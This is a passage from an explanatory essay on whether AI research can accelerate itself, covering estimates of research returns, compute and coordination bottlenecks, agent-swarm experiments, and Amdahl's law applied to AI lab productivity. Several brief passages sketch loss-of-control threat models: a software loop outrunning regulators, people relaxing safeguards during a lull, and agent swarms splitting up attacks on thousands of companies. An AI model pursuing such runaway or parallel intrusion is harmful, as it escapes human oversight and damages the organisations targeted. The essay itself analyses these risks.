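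The equation also ignores the delay between making an improvement and using it in research. By the thirty-first doubling in the r = 1.5 case, software would be doubling in two days, but a leading model takes about three months to train. Companies can improve an existing model faster than that, though not instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless this delay, the "generation time", rapidly approaches zero. A compulsory waiting period would keep it long.

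Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Such growth could still be fast enough to worry about. For example, if each generation took three months, and the first multiplied efficiency by 2, the next by 3, the next by 4 and so on, software would be 362,880 times as efficient after two years.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) does this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It measures improvement by the fall in computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, and research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. Two of the three 90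 per cent intervals include values below 1, and one extends down to 0.38.

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate was similar, at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the return at about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year, counting computing power as well as people as research input.

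These estimates depend heavily on the data. The measurements that Cunningham and colleagues list include a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms at the largest scale and a tenfold yearly improvement across the whole development process. If research input triples in both cases, the return is 0.8 with the first figure and 2.1 with the second.

Estimates of r could also be too high or too low because of the data behind them. Computing power grew rapidly during the years that researchers have studied, so some of the gains they credit to better software may have depended on it. If so, the true r with a fixed stock of chips is lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including these would raise r. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, because people in neighbouring fields contribute ideas and companies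 don't publish everything.

The estimates aren't independent confirmations, because Davidson is also an author of Chan and colleagues' paper, and Whitfill is also an author of Cunningham and colleagues'. The value of r is probably near 1, but no one can yet say with confidence whether it is above or below 1.

Progress could speed up sharply if the higher estimates are correct. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which means each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take five weeks.

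By that time, software would have doubled nine times instead of about four. It would be roughly two years ahead of the old trend, even if no single step was a jump. The equation would reach infinity less than two months later, so the calculation is already close to the point where the equation breaks down.

The value of λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas Chan and colleagues expect duplicated effort to make extra researchers less useful. This matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

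### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

People still do much of AI research, so a test of today's feedback also has to measure how much AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research input rises, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research input rises when AI becomes more capable. If the product is greater than 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

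One extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability, corresponds to algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent more efficient. If the return to research is 1, meaning that making algorithms 15 per cent more efficient takes 15 per cent more research input, then each extra point would have to increase research input by at least 15 per cent for the feedback loop to sustain itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would need to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15 per cent.

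The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. This estimate is probably too high, because the engineers may have overestimated their gains and because research depends on more than engineers' labour.

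This result is less reassuring than it looks. An average over 16 points can understate the effect of the most recent ones. If the first eight points had made engineers only 1.3 times as productive, each of the last eight would have added about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. The threshold also depends on the return to research, which is disputed. If the return were 1.5 instead of 1, the loop would need only about 10 per cent a point.

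Two of the paper's authors call these figures "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). Better data from AI companies would help, especially on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### Ideas get harder to find

In fields such as agriculture, computer hardware and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Some skeptics therefore expect AI research to get harder faster than AI systems get better at it.

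The model already includes this effect through β, and r can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find. In computer hardware, for example, Forethought estimates that each doubling of research has historically led to about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Those returns are far higher than most estimates for AI software. Chip progress still never exploded, because people did most of the research and their numbers did not grow as fast as the power of the chips.

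This also helps answer an objection from *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. The essay points out that engineers design chips with demanding software, which runs faster on better chips, yet no runaway improvement followed. Faster software helped with only part of the engineers' work, whereas AI systems could eventually replace the engineers.

The same essay makes a stronger point with smartphones, whose sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated. A feedback loop can be strong for years and then reach a limit that could not be seen in earlier data. Some parts of AI development have obvious limits. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double the program's speed.

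In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. Agents may quickly pick the low-hanging fruit and then run out of easy improvements, which would produce a short burst of progress.

Some evidence for this comes from NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants made training 33 times as fast over 82 successive steps. METR estimated that each further gain of 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. AI agents have so far made only small contributions. But the program they started from had few easy improvements left, so the test is better evidence of how hard it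 is to add to years of human work than of what agents could do in a newer area.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas on large numbers of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, many of those researchers might have nothing to run their experiments on.

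Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well thinking can replace computing power. If it is a good substitute, AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments and learning more from each. Otherwise, extra researchers soon add almost nothing, and the feedback loop dies out even when r looks high. They tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

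Whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion depends partly on how large experiments have to be. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, a fixed stock of chips can support a lot of research. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, each one needs more computing power as AI advances. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that, in that case, software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

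The scaling laws for loss show that researchers can sometimes predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, but some improvements depend on scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives large gains when developers use a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't, so a small experiment could have led researchers to underrate it.

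Scale can also limit the benefit of an improvement that researchers have already found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = training computing power × the smaller of software level and training computing power

Suppose training computing power is 100. Raising the software level from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more chips. Real AI progress is probably less rigid, but if it works even partly this way, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

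The world's computing power for AI has doubled about every seven months since 2022, so the feedback loop could continue as new chips arrive. But if the loop needs new chips to continue, it can't accelerate much faster than their supply, which depends on factories, electricity and money.

This objection to a rapid explosion driven by software alone is the hardest to dismiss. It is weaker against a slower acceleration, because AI could also help design and build the chips.

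### Automation is partial

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. But AI systems may be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and the work left to people could then limit how fast research advances.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study partial automation across the whole economy. When AI takes over a task, the labor available for it is no longer limited by the size of the population, because companies can use the proceeds of growth to buy more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, the working paper behind their article, describes two kinds of feedback. Progress in one area of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research and computing power.

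Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, growth would become explosive once that share reached 13 per cent. Automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating tasks in hardware research has the largest effect, about ten times that of automating tasks in the production of ordinary goods and services.

The 13 per cent figure is surprisingly low because the model lets a large increase in automated work make up for slow growth in human work. A car factory that could make unlimited engines but no more wheels would not produce more cars, and the model rules out bottlenecks of this kind. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset them. However, there is little data on which tasks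 will remain difficult to automate. Davidson and colleagues add that even above the threshold, a weak loop could take many decades to have its full effect.

Partial automation may also speed up progress in only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own improvement. AI systems can change a program, run it and immediately see whether it is faster, and similarly quick feedback helps them learn mathematics. In biology, they may have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

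They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would reduce some dangers, but not necessarily all. Breaking into a computer network is also a digital task with clear signs of success, so AI could quickly get better at it even if its usefulness in most jobs hardly changed.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

So far, the loop has consisted of AI systems writing better AI software. Forethought describes two others. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that leads to better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, including mining the materials and running the plants. The table gives its estimates, which it calls very rough:

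| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could accelerate alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies can collect data on how their own employees do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Chip production would also require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

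The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build. That alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots' design makes it faster. Scarce raw materials could slow it down, though in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages. Software progress isn't guaranteed to scale this way, because twice as many researchers don't necessarily find twice as many ideas.

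The loops can also support one another. Forethought estimates a 75 per cent chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90 per cent chance for all three loops together. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but their order is plausible.

The software loop matters most to someone worried about a sudden loss of control, because it could repeat several times before a government finished writing a rule, and it would need no new factories that outsiders could see. An acceleration that depended on chip production would give much more warning. In Forethought's gradual scenario, this acceleration begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later, as automation spreads through the supply chain.

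Forethought also describes a bumpy scenario, in which software quickly improves about a thousandfold, progress slows, and the hardware loops speed up later. During the slowdown, people might reasonably conclude that AI had reached its limit and relax their safeguards while robots were building the next generation of chip factories.

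## Coordination costs as a limit

A company that automates AI research might run millions of AI researchers at once. They would have to divide the work, share their findings and merge the results. Each step takes time and introduces errors. If these coordination costs grow faster than the workforce, extra workers eventually add nothing, and the feedback loop between AI and AI research weakens no matter how many chips the company has.

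### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n workers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 workers form 45 pairs and 1,000 workers form 499,500. Making the workforce 100 times as large therefore makes the number of pairs 11,100 times as large.

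Suppose each worker spends 1 per cent of the day talking to each colleague. Ten workers then get as much done as 9.1 undisturbed ones, and 50 get as much done as 25.5. A hundred workers get no more done than one, because each spends 99 per cent of the day talking.

Organisations avoid this with a hierarchy. If 1,000 workers report in tens to 100 managers, who report in tens to 10 senior managers under one director, the organisation needs only 1,110 links. But information gets lost along the way. A discovery in one division passes through five people before it reaches a worker in another, and if each of them passes on 90 per cent of what matters, only 59 per cent reaches that worker. The director also has to make decisions from summaries, and may become the slowest part of the organisation.

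AI agents can use a shared forum instead, so that 1,000 agents need only 1,000 connections. But if every agent posts one note and reads all the others, they still have to read notes 999,000 times in total, so a forum saves time only if agents know which notes to ignore.

### Hanson's case for exchange between projects

Markets let people use one another's work without coordinating directly. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that growth mostly happens this way, as many parties copy, buy and improve one another's innovations, and that none of them could have produced more than a small part of the total alone. Farming and industry raised growth over large regions partly because the techniques spread beyond the people who first used them. A secretive AI project would have to make every improvement itself, while its rivals drew on the whole economy. Hanson therefore expected many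 AI projects to advance roughly together.

Yudkowsky answered that AI projects may have little to trade. What one system has learned may be useless to another with a different design, whereas a system that improves itself can use every gain immediately. He also thought that self-improvement could become so fast that exchange with others would hardly matter.

Events since then have given both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. Openly available models have recently been only months behind the best ones on cyber tasks, which fits Hanson's view that ideas spread. But companies mostly copy one another's methods and, as Yudkowsky predicted, can't simply merge their trained networks.

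Hanson's argument is also more about who gains than about how fast the world as a whole progresses. If he is right, a jump by one isolated project is unlikely, but worldwide progress could still accelerate. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend a related view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the traditional picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, and expect an intelligence explosion to involve many interacting minds.

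A single company can now run thousands of AI agents (models that take actions with software tools), so it could contain something like an economy of its own. That would make a new form of Yudkowsky's scenario plausible, provided the agents work well together.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team design and task. In the simplest of the four team designs, agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. In the others, agents reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

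The results for five of the six kinds of task show how much depends on the work. Each figure is the change in success relative to a single agent:

| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Agents can do financial analysis in parallel, with one reading company filings while another reads the news. The average success rate rose from 35 per cent for a single agent to 63 per cent for a team with a coordinator.

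In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

Equal budgets make this a fair test of efficiency, but they also cause part of the penalty, because Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of thinking among more agents. A company with a growing AI workforce would instead increase the total by adding agents. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their formula for predicting performance accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation.

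Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for agents under a coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. But the share of tasks that ended in failure was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

Planning can suit a team if the plan has separable parts. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents had to improve a set of routes on a map. A team met the target in 39 of 40 runs and a single agent in 32. On a harder version with two floors, each team member handled only one floor. The team met both targets in 19 runs and the single agent in 9. The best of six separate attempts met both targets in 16, so most of the team's advantage could have come from making more attempts.

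Extra spending explains some other successes too. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* that teams beat single agents on long software tasks but cost three to seven times as much. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested agents on 134 simulated household tasks. A team did no better than a single agent with the same number of calls to the model, and matched the single agent when given two to three times the computing power.

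### Why larger teams gain less

The simplest way to use more agents is to let them work separately and keep the best result. This requires almost no coordination, but the returns still fall quickly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 agents should score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9.

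*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different numbers of AI agents on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips, formal mathematics and attacking a web browser. The agents used a fairly small open-weight model, worked for 12 hours and could check their scores automatically. Fifty separate agents achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 separate agents achieved.

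Ten agents that shared a forum usually beat the best of ten that worked alone. On one machine-learning task, the team averaged 79 points and the best solo agent averaged 69. But on all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, the score fell when they enlarged the team from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent.

On the formal mathematics task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 55. Dividing the 100 agents into teams was therefore more productive than keeping them all separate or putting them in one large group. Wang and colleagues also found that teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. In the financial tasks of Kim and colleagues, however, a coordinator produced the best results, so the value of a hierarchy seems to vary as much as the value of a team.

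Several other experiments found that adding agents stopped helping at a fairly small group size, though they measured different things. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developing applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. In larger groups, coordination used more tokens than dividing the work saved. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report, describes a game from NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses.

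*Avalon-M1* (2026) found that as organisations of agents grew, their code output rose less than proportionally and their public communication rose more than proportionally, a pattern similar to the one Brooks described. It also reports that Qian and colleagues organised more than a thousand agents in 2025 and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, eventually levelling off.

More capable models also show diminishing returns from adding agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to 100 agents. Going from one agent to ten produced most of the improvement. With two hours to work, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

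### Naam's argument about swarms

That last result is close to the central claim of *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam. He argues that adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence. A million agents could solve a great many ordinary problems in an afternoon and still fail at a problem that a hundred agents could not solve.

He thinks the evidence points to logarithmic returns or worse on hard problems. With logarithmic returns, going from 10 agents to 100 adds as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume far higher returns. The figures Chan and colleagues used imply that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress.

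Naam supports this with figures from inside OpenAI, where tokens per researcher grew 124-fold but experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. However, experiments also need chips and human attention, and a shortage of either could have limited their growth.

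The most impressive evidence against such a limit is OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. But Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". According to Understanding AI, he gave most of the credit to the underlying model and had no evidence that the task needed so many agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not paid to test this.

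Naam is probably right that extra copies of a model are a poor substitute for a better model on a single hard problem. His conclusion about AI research is less well supported. Most of the experiments give every agent the same task, and many of those tasks have a natural limit, since a program can only run so fast on a given chip. A research field contains thousands of problems, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of workers.

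A swarm that finishes a year's experiments in four months can also bring a more intelligent model sooner, even though the agents in the swarm are no cleverer. Brown did not expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times as fast any time soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold gain. Understanding AI cites a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher than single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time. The single agent could not do one of the tasks at all. These are a few examples, but they count against the claim that teams only save time.

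### Why copies might coordinate better than people

Brooks was writing about people, who take months to train and have their own careers. A copy of an AI agent starts with everything the original knew. If the original is good at a job, a company can create a thousand equally good workers within minutes, without having to pay them salaries or promote them.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) develops an extreme version of this idea for emulations, which are software copies of human brains. It argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. According to a LessWrong summary by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, most of their advantages come from how easy it is to duplicate software and preserve individuals with useful traits. Shulman thought such groups could help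 solve global coordination problems but could also override human values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treated the paper as an additional argument for Yudkowsky's view that a single powerful mind will rule the world.

Today's AI agents are not brain emulations, and copies of one model don't automatically share a goal, because each follows its own instructions and sees different information. But they can share weaknesses. If ten independent reviewers each catch half of all errors, only about one error in a thousand gets past all of them, whereas if all ten catch the same half, the other half gets through. Copies of a language model vary somewhat from one run to the next, so they fall between these two cases. Making agents more alike reduces how much they need to communicate, but it also reduces the diversity that makes a group useful.

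There is better evidence that AI developers can train agents to cooperate. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to send messages. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick writes that he had expected people to design organisations for AI agents carefully, much as they build companies. He now thinks organising work is another skill AI can learn.

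Large groups of agents already exchange a lot of information. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an incident in July 2026. A group of 1,200 contains 719,400 pairs, so the agents were not each writing separately to every other agent. These figures don't show how much of the communication was useful.

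Merging the work remains difficult. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin describes how the software company Cursor had a swarm build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept, but even Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, says it fell far short of polished software.

### A slower loop with uneven effects

Coordination costs alone are unlikely to stop AI progress. Scores fall in very large teams, but an organisation that uses smaller teams can keep gaining from extra agents, although each one adds less. Companies can also still make each agent more capable.

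Coordination costs are easy to count twice. Estimates of the returns parameter r come from fields where human researchers duplicated work and misunderstood one another, so the estimates already include human coordination costs. These costs would lower r further only if AI researchers coordinated worse than people do, or if the costs rose more steeply in groups larger than any human research field.

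Ord's analysis suggests that AI teams so far benefit from extra workers about as much as human teams do. He puts λ, the exponent for how well research scales with extra workers, between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, in line with economists' estimates for people. That is at most half the value of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the fast scenario from the previous section would take about three years, instead of 17 months, to make progress ten times as fast. The loop would still accelerate, but governments would have about twice as long to respond.

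This estimate becomes less reliable as the workforce grows. Nobody has published a controlled test with a million agents, and Naam's logarithmic curve could be right at that scale. With 10,000 times as many researchers, a company would progress about 250 times as fast if the exponent is 0.6, but only 2.5 times as fast if it is 0.1. Experiments with teams of ten or a hundred can't show which exponent is closer to the truth at that scale.

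Extra agents should help most with tasks that divide into parts and have answers a computer can check, such as writing faster code for chips or formal proofs. They should help least where each step depends on the last, and progress on those tasks will come more from better individual models.

Some dangerous work is also easy to divide. A group that wants to break into 10,000 companies can give each agent a different target, and the agents hardly need to communicate.

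## Modularity and bottlenecks as limits

How easily agents can share work depends partly on its modularity, the degree to which people can change one part of a system without disturbing the rest. If a program consists of separate parts, each team can improve one without waiting for the others, but if every part affects every other, one team's improvement may undo another's.

Modularity can speed up AI progress because separate parts are easier to improve. But once one part is much better than the others, improving it further achieves little because a slower part limits the whole system.

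### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) explained the advantage of modularity with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and joins ten of those units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current group.

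Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten of his groups. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch, but he used a shortcut that roughly doubles the answer. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million attempts to add a part for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000.

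Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief needs about 500. In the same way, AI researchers can progress much faster if they can test each part of a system on its own.

Few real systems separate this cleanly. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact only weakly, though each may be tightly connected inside. He imagined a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in one room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on the overall temperature of the other rooms, not on the temperature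 of each cubicle.

An AI company is somewhat modular. Engineers can spend weeks making a training program faster without consulting the people who collect data, but the next model depends on the work of both groups. The essay *Complex systems* (2011) points out that social systems often have overlapping parts, such as a business lobby that influences both a government department and a company's strategy. AI research has a similar overlap because every team draws on the same supply of computing power.

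### Amdahl's law

The standard way to calculate the effect of a bottleneck comes from computer design. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued against relying on many processors working in parallel. About 40 per cent of the instructions computers ran were for managing data, and it seemed that these had to run one after another. Engineers might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size. Amdahl concluded that extra processors could make the whole job at most five to seven times as fast.

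Later writers turned his argument into a formula, now called Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (slow share + fast share ÷ speed-up of the fast part)

The slow share is the proportion of the original time that went on work that gets no faster. The table shows the overall speed-up for three different slow shares:

| Slow share | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
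|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can speed up only half of research work, research can at most double in speed, however good AI becomes at that half. If it can speed up nine tenths, the limit is tenfold. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies this to laboratory science. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

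The formula assumes that the slow work stays slow. Amdahl noted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, although it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. Computers with many processors eventually succeeded, especially on problems such as training neural networks, where little of the work has to happen in order. A ceiling calculated from today's research could become outdated in the same way. If AI made half of research ten times as fast and later made the other half three times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 4.6.

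The formula also assumes that each result needs a fixed amount of slow work, but a researcher who can easily run 50 experiments may not need to think as hard about which one to run. The online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that an AI that chose experiments very well could partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process.

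### Eight times as much code

A dispute about Anthropic's productivity in 2026 depends on that second assumption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. It gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, although output began to climb during 2025. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also found that people could not review code as fast as Claude helped produce it, and describes this new bottleneck as an example of Amdahl's law.

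If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every result needed a fixed amount of code and of other work, faster coding could at most have doubled research output. The amount of code would also have at most doubled, because any more would have been useless. But it rose eightfold, so either extra code can replace some of the other work or much of it contributes little.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explored the first possibility with a standard economic formula:

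gain in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

With an eightfold increase and a share of one-half, the gain is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

An obvious objection is that researchers don't keep coding for half the day once coding is easy. They move their time to whatever is now slow. Kwa finds that this hardly changes the answer, provided they divide their time sensibly:

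| Relation between code and other work | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Intermediate | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easy to substitute | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, researchers have moved most of their coding time to other work, so they do about 1.7 times as much of that other work as before. They could still produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. In the last row, AI has made coding less than five times as fast, but researchers now do little besides coding.

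Amdahl's limit of two already assumes that researchers spend all the time they save on producing more results, so moving time to the slow part can't by itself raise the speedup above two. Kwa's estimates are higher because the extra code also makes each hour of other work more productive.

The result is more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed it was half, after asking people what seemed reasonable. His formula gives a gain of 1.9 if the share was 30 per cent and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent.

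The gain also depends on how much of the extra code is useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching a long experiment. If AI code is one and a half times as long as human code and half of it is worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the gain in output to about 1.6. Kwa replies that AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code output was only 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5, and some METR colleagues disagree.

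In a survey, Anthropic's staff typically reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded by estimating the gain at only about 1.55 times, with low confidence. Part of the gap may come from how people interpreted the question. Someone who finishes this week's tasks four times as fast may be doing many tasks that were not worth doing before. A company whose staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, would gain much more.

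A large gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress by much less, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research estimates that if staff work X times as fast with the same computing power, research goes X^0.55 times as fast. It also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't directly affect. If eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, these assumptions imply that research goes 1.8 times as fast and AI progress 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's own estimate is that researchers become 1.55 times as productive, which would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

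Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how its researchers divide their time and measuring how much of the new code its staff use. METR has since looked for bottlenecks inside the company. It expected no major ones over the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had no confidence in that conclusion.

The slow share may also be shrinking. Anthropic now uses Claude to review code, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in the wrong direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model from five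 months earlier. But in 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

### Would a modular AI economy prevent a runaway lead?

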